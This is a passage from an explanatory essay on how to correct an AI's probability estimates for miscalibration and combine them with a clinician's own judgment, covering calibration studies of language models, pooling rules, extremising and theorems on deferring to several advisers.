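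They also measured alignment on 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made in four tasks. An AI that guessed people's incomes from census data was not much worse calibrated than one that dated paintings, with an expected calibration error of 0.109 against 0.084. But the largest fall in the truth rate, where alignment allows none, was 0.298 for the incomes and 0.058 for the paintings. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later card game with 703 players. Recalibrating the AI by the players' confidence cut the largest such fall from 0.20 to 0.12, but the players' rate of making the best guess rose by only about 0.02.

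Alignment also makes it easier to learn how to use an AI. A user may otherwise have to learn separately what to do for every combination of her confidence and the AI's figure, but with perfect alignment she needs only one threshold on the AI's figure for each level of her confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that she can then keep her expected losses within a limit that doesn't depend on how many different figures the AI can report.

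### What post-training does to language models

An image classifier outputs a probability by design, but a language model can produce two kinds. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text, and it can also state a probability in its answer if asked. A user normally sees only the stated probability.

Early research, mostly from 2022 to 2024, found that the token probabilities of base models, which have only learned to predict text, were fairly well calibrated. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made calibration worse, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for similar calibration figures in developers' reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They call this check an illustration and say they may have missed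 some cases, but a hospital can't count on the supplier to provide a calibration record.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares the calibration of base and post-trained versions of open models on 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models mostly gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, but the post-trained versions gave many of theirs a probability of 0.95 or more.

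*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that training on people's preferences between answers can harm calibration because it doesn't use a proper scoring rule, whereas base-model training does. In a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version further trained only on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes how the reward models that score answers during training can also cause overconfidence, because they often favour confident answers, right or wrong.

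If the base model is still available, it can help recalibrate the finished model. *BaseCal* (2026) mentions a method that picks the temperature at which the finished model's probabilities match those of its base version. This doesn't require known outcomes, but the result can only be as well calibrated as the base model.

### Stated probabilities or token probabilities?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a model's stated probability or its token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result depends heavily on the prompt. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer and stated probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the token probability.

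The same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which measure had the lower calibration error. The shift also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. A correction fitted to token probabilities therefore applies only to the prompt that produced them.

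### Exam questions and forecasts

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated probabilities of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Across the question sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

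One of the tests varied only the difficulty of a single type of question. The models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and a minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables supplied the true probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the truth was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when the truth was 92%. Subtracting nine points from every stated probability would correct the overall average, but it would make the estimates for the easy questions less accurate.

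Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other models. But *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models became miscalibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better probabilities.

To test forecasts, Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a calibration error of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the Brier score of 0.24 from always reporting the base rate of 40%. It gave 20 claims a probability of 0.9 or more, and 14 came true. It was almost certainly overconfident at that level, but with so few claims the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.48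 to 0.85.

The other four models had calibration errors from 0.284 to 0.395, but those figures probably overstate the problem. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2, which had the worst score, gave a probability below 50% only once. If its answers had matched its probabilities, it would have said "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and then given a high number, presumably its confidence in "no". If so, it was 80% confident on average and 65% accurate, a gap of 15 points. The other three models show a similar mismatch. Before correcting an AI's number, the doctor should check which claim it refers to.

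Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket, with no other information. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The larger of two older Qwen models did no better than the base rate, and the smaller did worse. Models that can search for news might do better. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions for the 104 matches, and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

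These results support a general suspicion of overconfidence, especially on hard questions. But they don't give the doctor a correction to copy, because the errors vary too much between models and question types, and developers have already replaced most of the models tested.

### When the record stops applying

A correction assumes that the next case resembles the past ones. Suppose the 200 claims came from a hospital where half of the patients have pneumonia, and the new patient is at a clinic where one in ten has it. As with the AI trained at a different hospital, the doctor can keep the likelihood ratio from the record, 0.78/0.22 or about 3.5, and multiply it by the clinic's prior odds of 1/9. If the AI gives the new patient a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, the corrected probability is about 0.28.

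That repair works when only the base rate has changed. If the cases themselves are unfamiliar, the AI may be much worse in ways that don't show in the old record. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, when confidence was averaged over repeated answers, the calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training to improve calibration cut these to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still slightly larger than the error on familiar ones had been before the training.

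A calibration record can mislead while some outcomes are still pending. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 claims that some company will launch a product within a year. After six months, 30 products have launched, and the other 70 claims can't be judged false until the year ends. Anyone who counts only the settled claims will find that all 30 came true. The remedy is to wait for the deadline and then count every claim, including forgotten ones.

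Some outcomes are never observed, because people decide which ones to look for. Suppose the AI gives each of 200 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease, and the doctor orders a definitive test only for the 80 who worry her. Half of those have the disease, so the AI's estimate looks too low. If 20 of the 120 untested patients also have it, the true rate is 60 out of 200, which matches the estimate. Testing a random 30 of the 120 would probably reveal about five cases, which is enough to expose the error. Such a check isn't always possible because, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out, nobody can see whether a treatment would have helped a patient who didn't receive it. The 2026 result on learning from experience assumes that the user always sees the outcome, so it doesn't cover cases where outcomes are unobserved.

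The AI may also change while the patients stay the same. A supplier might correct the AI's overconfidence without telling the hospital, so that it reports 0.78 where it used to report 0.9. A doctor who kept applying the old temperature of 1.74 would then turn a correct 0.78 into 0.67. She also can't assume that a new version is at least as good. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement from newer Claude versions, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Months of working with the AI may also change what the doctor means by "confident".

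To catch such changes, the hospital has to keep recording outcomes after it has fitted the correction. If the share of claims rated 0.9 that come true fell from 78% to 60%, 50 new claims would usually be enough to show it, but a fall to 73% could take several hundred. When the hospital knows that the model, the prompt or the AI's inputs have changed, it should start a new record at once and give the old one no more weight than a few claims.

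## Combining the AI's probability with your own

Once the doctor has corrected the AI's figure, she needs a formula to combine it with her own. Suppose the corrected figure is still 0.30, and the patient's history has taken her to 0.80. Three rules are in common use, and each gives a different answer:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | average of the two probabilities | 0.55 |
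| Log-odds or geometric pooling | average of the two log-odds | 0.57 |
| Multiplying odds | doctor's odds × AI's odds ÷ prior odds | 0.63 |

The first two results give the doctor and the AI equal weight, and the third assumes a base rate of one half. With a weight of *w* on the AI, linear pooling is

$$p = w \, p_{AI} + (1 - w) \, p_{doctor}$$

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, credits this rule to French (1956) and Stone (1961). In 1974, DeGroot developed it into a model in which group members repeatedly average one another's opinions.

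Log-odds pooling takes the same kind of average, but of log-odds instead of probabilities. The AI's log-odds of −0.85 and the doctor's +1.39 average to +0.27, which is a probability of 0.57. The method is also called geometric pooling because the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the two odds.

The third rule gave the doctor 0.63 when she and the AI had separate evidence. Some philosophers call the version without the division "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others". This version is correct only when the base rate is one half and the prior odds are therefore 1.

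### When each rule is exact

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the two figures describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. In the paper's example, someone asks whether a claim about "Cambridge" is true without specifying the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a probability of 0.30 for one city and 0.80 for the other, and the two readings are equally likely, its overall probability is the average, 0.55.

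In such cases the weights are the probabilities of the alternatives. The doctor used linear pooling when she didn't know whether the AI had read the history. She averaged 0.30, the correct probability if it had, with 0.63, the correct probability if it hadn't. So linear pooling suits doubts about which source to believe, as long as resolving the doubt would show that one of the two figures is right.

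Multiplying odds is correct when both figures are calibrated and start from the same base rate, and the evidence behind them is independent given the outcome. Averaging works poorly in this case because it treats the scan and the history as competing estimates rather than two facts about the same patient.

Log-odds pooling with equal weights is exact in some less obvious cases, such as when the base rate is one half and the doctor and the AI each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence supports. In the example, the history then justifies odds of only 2, and the scan justifies odds of 0.65. Multiplying those gives odds of 1.31, or a probability of 0.57. Averaging the reported log-odds gives the same answer, because halving each figure corrects the exaggeration and adding the halves combines the evidence.

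It is also exact when both figures are based on the same evidence, and when they summarise samples of equal size that one wants to average. Suppose two hospitals each check 20 of an AI's answers, and find 12 errors and 18 errors. Each hospital starts with no opinion about the error rate and ends with a probability distribution over its possible values. The geometric pool of the two distributions matches the result of finding 15 errors in 20 answers, whereas multiplying them gives the result for 30 errors in 40. Multiplying is right if the hospitals checked different answers. If they may have checked some of the same ones, the geometric pool avoids counting any answer twice.

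### Why the right answer can lie above both figures

At a base rate of 0.2, the doctor's 0.80 and the AI's 0.30 combine to 0.87 if their evidence is independent. The prior odds are 1/4. The AI's evidence from the scan multiplies them by 1.71, and the doctor's evidence from the history multiplies them by 16, giving odds of 6.9. As with the AI trained at a hospital where pneumonia was rare, the AI's estimate raises the doctor's credence even though it is lower than hers, because it is above the base rate.

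| Base rate | Correct credence from 0.30 and 0.80, with independent evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The combined probability lies between the two figures only when the base rate does. At a base rate of 0.3, the scan gives the doctor no new information, so her probability stays at 0.80. At 0.9, both findings are evidence against the disease. No weighted average of the probabilities or of their log-odds can give the answer in the first or last row.

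Agreement can be just as misleading. If the base rate is 0.50 and the doctor and the AI both report 0.80, the right credence is 0.80 if they have read the same evidence in the same way, and 0.94 if their evidence is independent. The two averaging rules give 0.80 in both cases.

People can also learn from agreement when they have the same evidence. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) discusses David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident about the dose of a drug and an equally qualified colleague who is 96% confident. Averaging the two figures would make the first doctor slightly less confident. But part of her 3% doubt is presumably about whether she has made a mistake, which is less likely given that her colleague separately reached the same dose, so she should become more confident. An AI's agreement could reassure her in the same way if the AI doesn't tend to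 make the same mistakes as she does.

### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues simulated these situations with 100,000 rounds each, and scored the rules by a betting game. In each round, a player divides all her money between "true" and "false" in proportion to the pooled probability, and doubles whatever she placed on the correct answer. Her money grows fastest if she uses the correct probability. The table shows how much growth each rule loses per round, in bits, where losing one bit in total means ending up with half as much money:

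| Situation | Average | Log-odds average | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative readings of a question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These small differences compound. A player who averages when the evidence is independent has 54% of the best player's money after ten rounds, and about 1/478 of it after a hundred. Multiplying odds when the figures describe alternative readings is worse than ignoring both sources and always answering 0.5. In a version with a base rate of 0.3, a player who forgot to divide out the prior odds lost 0.056 bits a round.

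Of the three rules, log-odds averaging has the smallest worst-case loss, at 0.070 bits, so it is a reasonable compromise for someone who can't tell which situation she is in. Each rule has zero loss in one situation because the simulations assumed the conditions that make it exact. The simulations measure how much is lost by using the wrong rule, but not how often real pairs of reports resemble each situation.

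A test that counts only correct verdicts would not reveal these differences. At a base rate of one half, all three rules give a result above 0.5 exactly when the two figures add up to more than 1, so the same answer is always more likely under all three. At other thresholds, the choice of rule can change the decision. If treatment is worthwhile above 0.60, the doctor should treat at 0.63 but not at 0.55 or 0.57.

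Tammet and colleagues also simulated a choice between releasing an answer and sending it for human review. They set the loss from releasing a faulty answer at 1 and the loss from review at 0.2. With independent evidence, averaging raised the avoidable loss by about a tenth, from the minimum of 0.165 to 0.182, a much smaller penalty than the betting game suggests.

### Averaging with a single AI

The doctor might decide in advance to average her own credence with whatever the AI reports. Romeijn, building on work by Genest and Schervish (1985), shows what she would have to believe for this to be coherent. If her credence is *r* and the AI reports *q*, her new credence will be *wq* + (1 − *w*)*r*. By the averaging property of Reflection, her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she may end up with:

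$$r = w \, E(q) + (1 - w) \, r$$

Unless *w* is zero, she can therefore plan to average only if E(*q*), the report she expects from the AI on average, equals her own credence *r*.

The doctor's credence is 0.80, but she expects the AI's reports to average 0.51, because the AI gives 0.30 to 38 of every 250 patients with this history and 0.55 to the other 212. With equal weights, she would move to 0.55 after the lower report and to 0.675 after the higher one. She would therefore know before opening the report that it would lower her credence.

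Genest and Schervish found that a version of linear pooling survives when the condition fails, with an added constant. One way to write it is

$$\text{new credence} = r + w \, (q - E(q))$$

so that the doctor responds to the difference between the AI's report and the one she expected. With a weight of 0.79, this takes her from 0.80 to 0.63 if the AI reports 0.30, and to 0.83 if it reports 0.55. Both are correct, given the numbers of patients in the example. The 0.55 raises her credence, though it is far below 0.80, because it is higher than the AI's usual report for patients like hers.

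This formula fits exactly here only because the AI has two possible reports, and a straight line can pass through any two points. If the AI could report more values, the correct credences would usually follow a curve. Simple averaging fails most obviously when the AI reports 0 or 1. If the AI has conclusive evidence that the patient is healthy and reports 0, a doctor who gives that report half the weight still ends up with a credence of 0.40.

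If the AI reports 0, log-odds pooling and multiplying odds would both take her probability to 0, even if the AI is overconfident and whatever else she knows. If her own probability were 1, neither formula would give an answer. She should therefore limit the AI's figures to values its record can support.

### When new evidence arrives

Suppose a blood test now comes back positive. The doctor and the AI agree that this happens with 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't, whatever their histories and scans. She can pool the two original figures and then update the result on the test, or update each figure first and then pool. With equal weights for the averages, and a base rate of one half, she gets:

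| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Log-odds average | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Multiplying odds, with the test divided out once | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The order of pooling and updating matters for linear pooling but not for log-odds pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem by Madansky (1964) showing that a linear pool is guaranteed to give the same answer in either order only if one person has all the weight. If the doctor multiplies odds after updating both figures on the shared test, she has to divide out one copy of the test, as she does with the shared base rate. If she forgets, she gets 0.96.

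This is a weaker objection to linear pooling than it seems. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then learn that Sugar won. It seems right to give Daniel's opinion about today's race more weight than before, and Raiffa (1968) proved a theorem that supports this.

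The same adjustment works for the doctor. She had given a positive test a probability of 0.68, and the AI had given it 0.38, so the weight on her figure should rise from 0.50 to 0.64. Updating first and then averaging with the new weights gives 0.83, the same as pooling first. If the weights are the probabilities that each source is the one to believe, they must change when one source predicts the evidence better than the other.

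### Why averages are too cautious

Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill. The doctor and the AI each give a 0.8 probability of illness to 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and 0.2 to everyone else. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent. They both give 0.8 to 340 patients, of whom 320 are ill, so the true rate is 0.94. When both give 0.2, the true rate is 0.06. Averaging their probabilities leaves these forecasts at 0.8 and 0.2, which is underconfident in both cases.

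According to Tammet and colleagues, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that, under certain conditions, an average of differing calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Each forecaster's probabilities already varied in line with the differences between patients. Averaging cancels some of that variation wherever the forecasters disagree, so the averages vary too little.

This is not an objection to averaging in the "Cambridge" case, because neither figure there is calibrated for the question as asked. If the same two figures came up for many such questions, 55% of the claims would be true, although one source always gave 0.30 and the other 0.80.

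A common remedy, called extremising, is to move the pooled forecast further from 0.5 by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With two sources, a factor of 1 gives plain log-odds pooling, and a factor of 2 gives the same result as multiplying the two sources' odds when the base rate is one half. According to Tammet and colleagues, extremising improved scores in the forecasting tournaments that Baron and colleagues and Satopää and colleagues studied in 2014.

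The best factor depends on how much evidence the sources share and whether they understate their log-odds. In the simulations, it was 1 when both reports rested on the same observation and 2 when they rested on independent ones. It was 4 when the observations were independent and both sources reported half the log-odds they should have. When each source had one shared observation and one of its own, the best factor was 1.2, but using it still lost 0.044 bits a round.

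A single extremising factor can't handle partly shared evidence. Suppose another patient comes from a group in which the base rate of pneumonia is one half. The doctor and the AI both know that he has a fever, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Only the doctor knows that he has no cough, and only the AI has seen that his scan is clear. Those two findings each have a ratio of 1/3, and all three findings are independent given the diagnosis. The doctor and the AI each reach odds of 4/3 and report 0.57. But the three findings together give odds of 4/9, so the correct credence is 0.31. No extremising factor could turn two reports above 0.5 into an answer below it.

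The doctor can get there by dividing out the shared evidence once, just as she does with the base rate:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\text{doctor's odds} \times \text{AI's odds}}{\text{odds on the evidence they share}}$$

Here the shared odds are 4, from the base rate and the fever together, and (4/3 × 4/3)/4 = 4/9.

Extremising from 0.5 also gives the wrong answer when the base rate is not 0.5. If one patient in five has the disease and two independent sources both report 0.30, the correct credence is 0.42, but extremising with a factor of 2 gives 0.16. The doctor should move the forecast away from the base rate, which here means raising it.

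### Bokros's weighted deference

Bokros's rule turns a person's doubt about whether an authority is better placed to judge into a weight:

$$\text{new credence} = s \times \text{authority's credence} + (1 - s) \times \text{own earlier credence}$$

Here *s* is the person's credence that the authority is superior, meaning that its expected accuracy on the claim is higher than her own. If *s* is 1, she defers completely. If she regards the authority as an equal, *s* is 0.5 and she splits the difference.

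Suppose the AI has read both the history and the scan, so the doctor has no evidence that it lacks. If she is 90% sure that the AI is superior, learning its estimate of 0.30 lowers her probability from 0.80 to 0.35.

Bokros uses the value of *s* after the person has heard the verdict, so an absurd verdict can lower trust in its source. Suppose a superior AI would give a figure as low as 0.30 to only 10% of patients like this one, and an inferior AI would do so for 60% of them. The low report then reduces the doctor's credence in the AI's superiority from 0.9 to 0.6, and her credence in pneumonia falls only to 0.50. This is a sensible way to treat the physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. It also means that the doctor can't look up a fixed weight for each AI.

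Bokros restricts the rule to cases where the less accurate party has no extra evidence, so it doesn't cover the original doctor, who has seen a patient history that the AI hasn't. The rule is easy to extend to her case by replacing the AI's 0.30 with 0.63, which should be her credence supposing the AI reads scans well. If she keeps her 0.80 supposing it doesn't, a weight of 0.9 on the 0.63 gives 0.65.

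Superiority is also not quite the right condition for the weight. Alice, the rain forecaster, is more accurate than her listeners, but they should still treat her 0.75 as 0.70. And an AI that is less accurate than the doctor can still give her useful evidence, so she shouldn't always keep her old credence when she learns that it is inferior. The rule is exact if the only possibilities are that the AI has used all her evidence correctly or that it has malfunctioned and produced a figure unrelated to the patient. The weight is then her credence, given the report, that the AI is working. A hospital could use maintenance records to estimate how often the AI malfunctions, but nobody can directly observe whether it is superior on a single claim.

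### What a weight measures

Romeijn reviews several older interpretations of the weights in linear pooling. One is that a weight is the probability that a person's opinion is correct, but it is hard to say what would make an estimate of 0.30 correct. Another, close to Bokros's, is that it is the probability that the person outranks everyone else, but this doesn't explain the ranking. A weight could also be an accuracy score or a rating of trust.

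His own proposal is to ask about error rates. The doctor imagines that the AI is nearly certain one way or the other, and will report simply that the patient has pneumonia or that he doesn't. She then answers two questions:

1. If he has pneumonia, how likely is the AI to report that he doesn't?
2. If he doesn't, how likely is it to report that he does?

The weight is 1 minus the sum of the two answers. If her probability of pneumonia is 0.80 and she answers 0.1 and 0.4, the weight is 0.5. A report of pneumonia should then raise her probability to 0.90, and a report of no pneumonia should lower it to 0.40. Bayes' theorem gives the same results.

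But those answers were chosen to satisfy the condition that she expects the AI's reports to average to her own credence. Suppose she answers 0.2 and 0.1 instead. The weight is then 0.7, and a report of no pneumonia would move her credence to 0.24, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.47. With answers like these, she should use the error rates directly instead of the weight.

The condition also ties the weight to one starting probability. An AI with error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 satisfies it for a doctor who starts at 0.80, but not if she starts at 0.50. So even if the AI's error rates never change, she can't use the weight that worked for one patient for all the others. Romeijn regards the method as a first step, and it is most useful for making someone say what she means when she gives an AI "70% of the weight".

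### Estimating weights from a record

If the doctor has written down her own credence for each past patient before seeing the AI's, she can estimate the weights from the outcomes. She extends the correction line for a single forecaster to two:

$$\text{new log-odds} = b + w_1 \times \text{AI's log-odds} + w_2 \times \text{doctor's log-odds}$$

Statisticians call this logistic regression. It picks the three numbers that would have given the best logarithmic score on the past cases. The weights don't have to add up to 1. If both sources are calibrated and their evidence is independent, both weights should come out near 1, and *b* should be minus the prior log-odds. If both are calibrated but always give the same probability, their weights should add up to about 1, though you can't tell from the record how to divide that total between them.

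The weights measure how far to stretch or shrink each figure, not how much to trust its source. Tammet and colleagues simulated one source that doubled its log-odds and another that halved them. The best weights were 1/2 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second got four times as much weight although its evidence was no better. Using the best single weight for both would have lost 0.100 bits a round. A doctor can avoid confusing weight with trust by correcting each figure separately before combining them.

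Their simulations took the weights and the overlap as known, so they don't show how well anyone can estimate them. Estimated weights also reflect the average overlap in past cases, so they would still give the wrong probability for the patient with the shared fever, where the error depends on which findings the two sources have in common.

### When the doctor has no record

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies how well anyone can combine two forecasts without knowing the base rate or the forecasters' evidence. It measures a combination rule by the largest possible gap between the rule's expected squared error and that of someone who knew everything.

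If the evidence is independent given the outcome, a weighted sum of log-odds keeps this gap below 0.0226, according to a numerical search for the worst case. No rule can guarantee a gap below about 0.0225. Log-odds pooling is therefore nearly the best possible choice for someone who knows only that the evidence is independent in this way, but a gap of that size still corresponds to a typical distance of 0.15 from the best available probability.

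Forecasts of future events can break that assumption even when the sources have nothing in common. For example, suppose a patient has one of two equally common conditions, one giving him an 80% chance of returning to hospital and the other a 20% chance. Two sources each see a different independent test that is 90% reliable at identifying his condition. If both tests point to the worse condition, each source reports 74%. The correct combined figure is 79%, since no test of his present condition can take it above 80%, but multiplying the odds gives 89%. Chen and colleagues prove that such cases are harder. Their rule's worst gap rises to 0.0255, and no rule can get it below 0.0234.

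If the evidence can be related in any way, the worst gap is 0.25, and no rule improves on always answering 0.5. This worst case can arise when the evidence is informative only in combination. Suppose a claim is true if two fair coins match, and each source sees one coin. Both sources always report 0.5, though together they could determine whether the coins match. A formula that uses only the two reports can't recover the missing information, so the doctor would have to ask about the evidence itself.

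### Choosing a rule and its weights

The doctor should begin by correcting each figure for calibration and finding out what base rate it assumes. After that, her choice depends mainly on how the AI's evidence relates to hers:

| Relation between the two figures | Rule and weights | Result from 0.30 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| They describe alternative cases, and one applies | Average, weighted by the probability of each case | 0.55 if equally likely |
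| The AI has used all her evidence well, or has malfunctioned | Bokros's rule, weighted by the probability that it is working | 0.35 at a weight of 0.9 |
| Their evidence is independent | Multiply odds and divide by the prior odds | 0.63 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.87 at 0.2 |
| They share some evidence that she can identify | Multiply odds and divide by the odds on what they share | 0.52 if the shared odds are 1.6 |
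| The overlap is unknown, but there is a long record | Log-odds, with weights estimated from the record | Depends on the record |
| The overlap is unknown, and there is no record | Log-odds, with equal weights | 0.57 |

The last row is a fallback. She can check how much her decision depends on it by recalculating the combined probability under the other assumptions she finds plausible. If the results all fall on the same side of her treatment threshold, she can act without deciding which assumptions are right.

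If they don't, she should find out more about the overlap before she refines the weights. When Tammet and colleagues simulated two alternative cases with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, weighting the cases equally lost only 0.022 bits a round. Averaging independent evidence lost four times as much.

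## Using several AIs or advisers at once

The doctor might ask a second AI about the same patient. Gallow shows in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no coherent set of credences fits three plans that seem sensible in this case. The plans are to adopt an AI's figure if she hears only that one, to take a weighted average if she hears both and they differ, and to allow for the possibility that they differ until she has asked. Richard Bradley proved the same result independently, according to *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*.

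### The proof

Let A and B be the two reports, and suppose that her credence after hearing both would be wA + (1 − w)B, where 0 < w < 1.

1. Suppose she hears only that A is a. Her credence is then the average of the credences she might have after also hearing B, which is wa + (1 − w)E(B | A = a).
2. Matching the first AI requires this to equal a, so E(B | A = a) = a. Whatever the first AI reports, she must expect the second AI's report to average the same.
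3. The same reasoning with the AIs swapped gives E(A | B = b) = b.
4. By step 2, the average of A × B equals the average of A². By step 3, it also equals the average of B².
5. The average of (A − B)² is therefore E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0. A square is never negative, so she must be certain that the two reports will be the same.

Two good AIs will normally break the condition in step 2. Suppose a second AI replaces the doctor in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. Both AIs are calibrated, their errors are independent, and each reports either 0.8 or 0.2. The first AI reports 0.8 for 500 patients, and because it is calibrated, 400 of them are ill. For the same 500 patients, the second AI reports 0.8 in 340 cases and 0.2 in 160, so its reports average 0.61. Averaging the two AIs' reports for each patient would predict only 352 ill patients (0.8 × 340 + 0.5 × 160).

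Choosing different weights for different pairs of reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she requires only that a figure be correct when both AIs give it. Then 80% of the 340 patients with two reports of 0.8 are ill. But the first AI's 0.8 is correct overall only if 80% of the 160 patients on whom the AIs differ are ill, and the second AI's 0.2 is correct overall only if 20% of them are.

Gallow's example has this structure. A friend remembers that two weather forecasters both said 1/3, but not whether each figure was the chance of rain or of dry weather. Gallow blames the plan to adopt a forecaster's probability when you hear only that forecaster. In the medical example, the better explanation is that you shouldn't simply adopt an agreed estimate of 0.8, since 320 of those 340 patients are ill.

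### Other rules and larger groups

*How to serve two epistemic masters* (Wroński and Gyenis 2024) extends the result to every pooling rule that gives an answer strictly between two reports when they differ and keeps the shared figure when they agree. Log-odds pooling with weights that add up to 1 is such a rule. The proof assumes that each adviser has finitely many possible reports, which is true of any AI that rounds to two decimal places.

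*How to serve two epistemic masters*, a 2019 blog post with the same title, gives the intuition. If the lowest figure either AI ever reports is 0.05, and the first AI reports it, the second AI's figure must be the same or higher. Any compromise between them is therefore above 0.05 whenever they differ. If she heard only the first AI's report, her credence would be an average of these compromises, so it would exceed 0.05 unless the second AI was certain to report 0.05 too. But deferring to the first AI requires a credence of exactly 0.05, so the AIs must always agree at the lowest figure. With those cases set aside, the same argument applies to the next lowest figure, and so on.

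*A Trilemma* extends the result to any finite number of advisers, so adding more doesn't help. The result also applies when one of the advisers is the doctor herself. If she plans to match the credence she will reach after reading the history, to match the AI's credence, and to compromise if they differ, she has to be certain in advance that they won't differ. Both Gallow and *A Trilemma* treat this result as a problem for conciliationism, the policy of moving towards an equally able person's opinion.

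Whether you can match one adviser also depends on who the other one is. In an example by Wroński and Gyenis, a child picks a cookie at random, and a parent wants to know whether it had a peanut butter filling. One teacher remembers only the cookie's colour and reports 0.4 or 0.6. Another remembers only its shape and reports 0.3 or 0.7. A parent who compromises between them can match the first teacher but not the second, because the first never reports more than 0.6, so any compromise with a report of 0.7 is below 0.7. If the first teacher reported 0.2 or 0.9 instead, the parent could match the second. Wroński and Gyenis find this troubling and suspect that exact matching is the wrong definition of trust.

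### Ways out

The doctor could give up exact matching. In Gallow's weather example, someone who averages the forecasts could respond to a single forecast of 1/3 with a credence of 5/12. Or the doctor could rank the forecasters, match the higher-ranked one and let that forecast override the other. In Gallow's version, hearing only the lower-ranked forecaster's forecast of 1/3 leaves the listener's credence at 1/2.

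Someone who consults two advisers may still come close to matching both exactly. Wroński and Gyenis construct a case in which the advisers differ 4% of the time, and never by more than 0.1. By averaging their reports, she can match one adviser exactly and the other to within 0.002. In another of their cases, where one adviser reports 0.2 or 0.8 and the other 0.4 or 0.6, the gap is 0.13. So the theorem matters little in practice when two AIs nearly always agree, although the second AI then adds little.

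Multiplying odds can also work, because the result may lie outside the range between the two reports. In the medical example, it gives the true rates of 0.94 when both AIs report 0.8 and 0.5 when they differ. Of the 500 patients for whom the first AI reports 0.8, 320 are ill among those where the AIs agree and 80 among those where they differ, for a total of 400, or 80%. The doctor can therefore adopt either AI's probability when it is the only one available and still be coherent.

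Wroński and Gyenis show that this works for the two teachers, but not when one adviser reports 0.7 or 0.8 and the other reports 0.6 or 0.9. If the first adviser reports 0.8, either report from the second raises the result above 0.8, so the results can't average 0.8. But Wroński and Gyenis use the version of the rule that doesn't divide by the prior odds. If the base rate is 0.75, dividing by the prior odds of 3 turns 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.67, and 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.92. If the advisers' evidence is independent, she can then match both of them.

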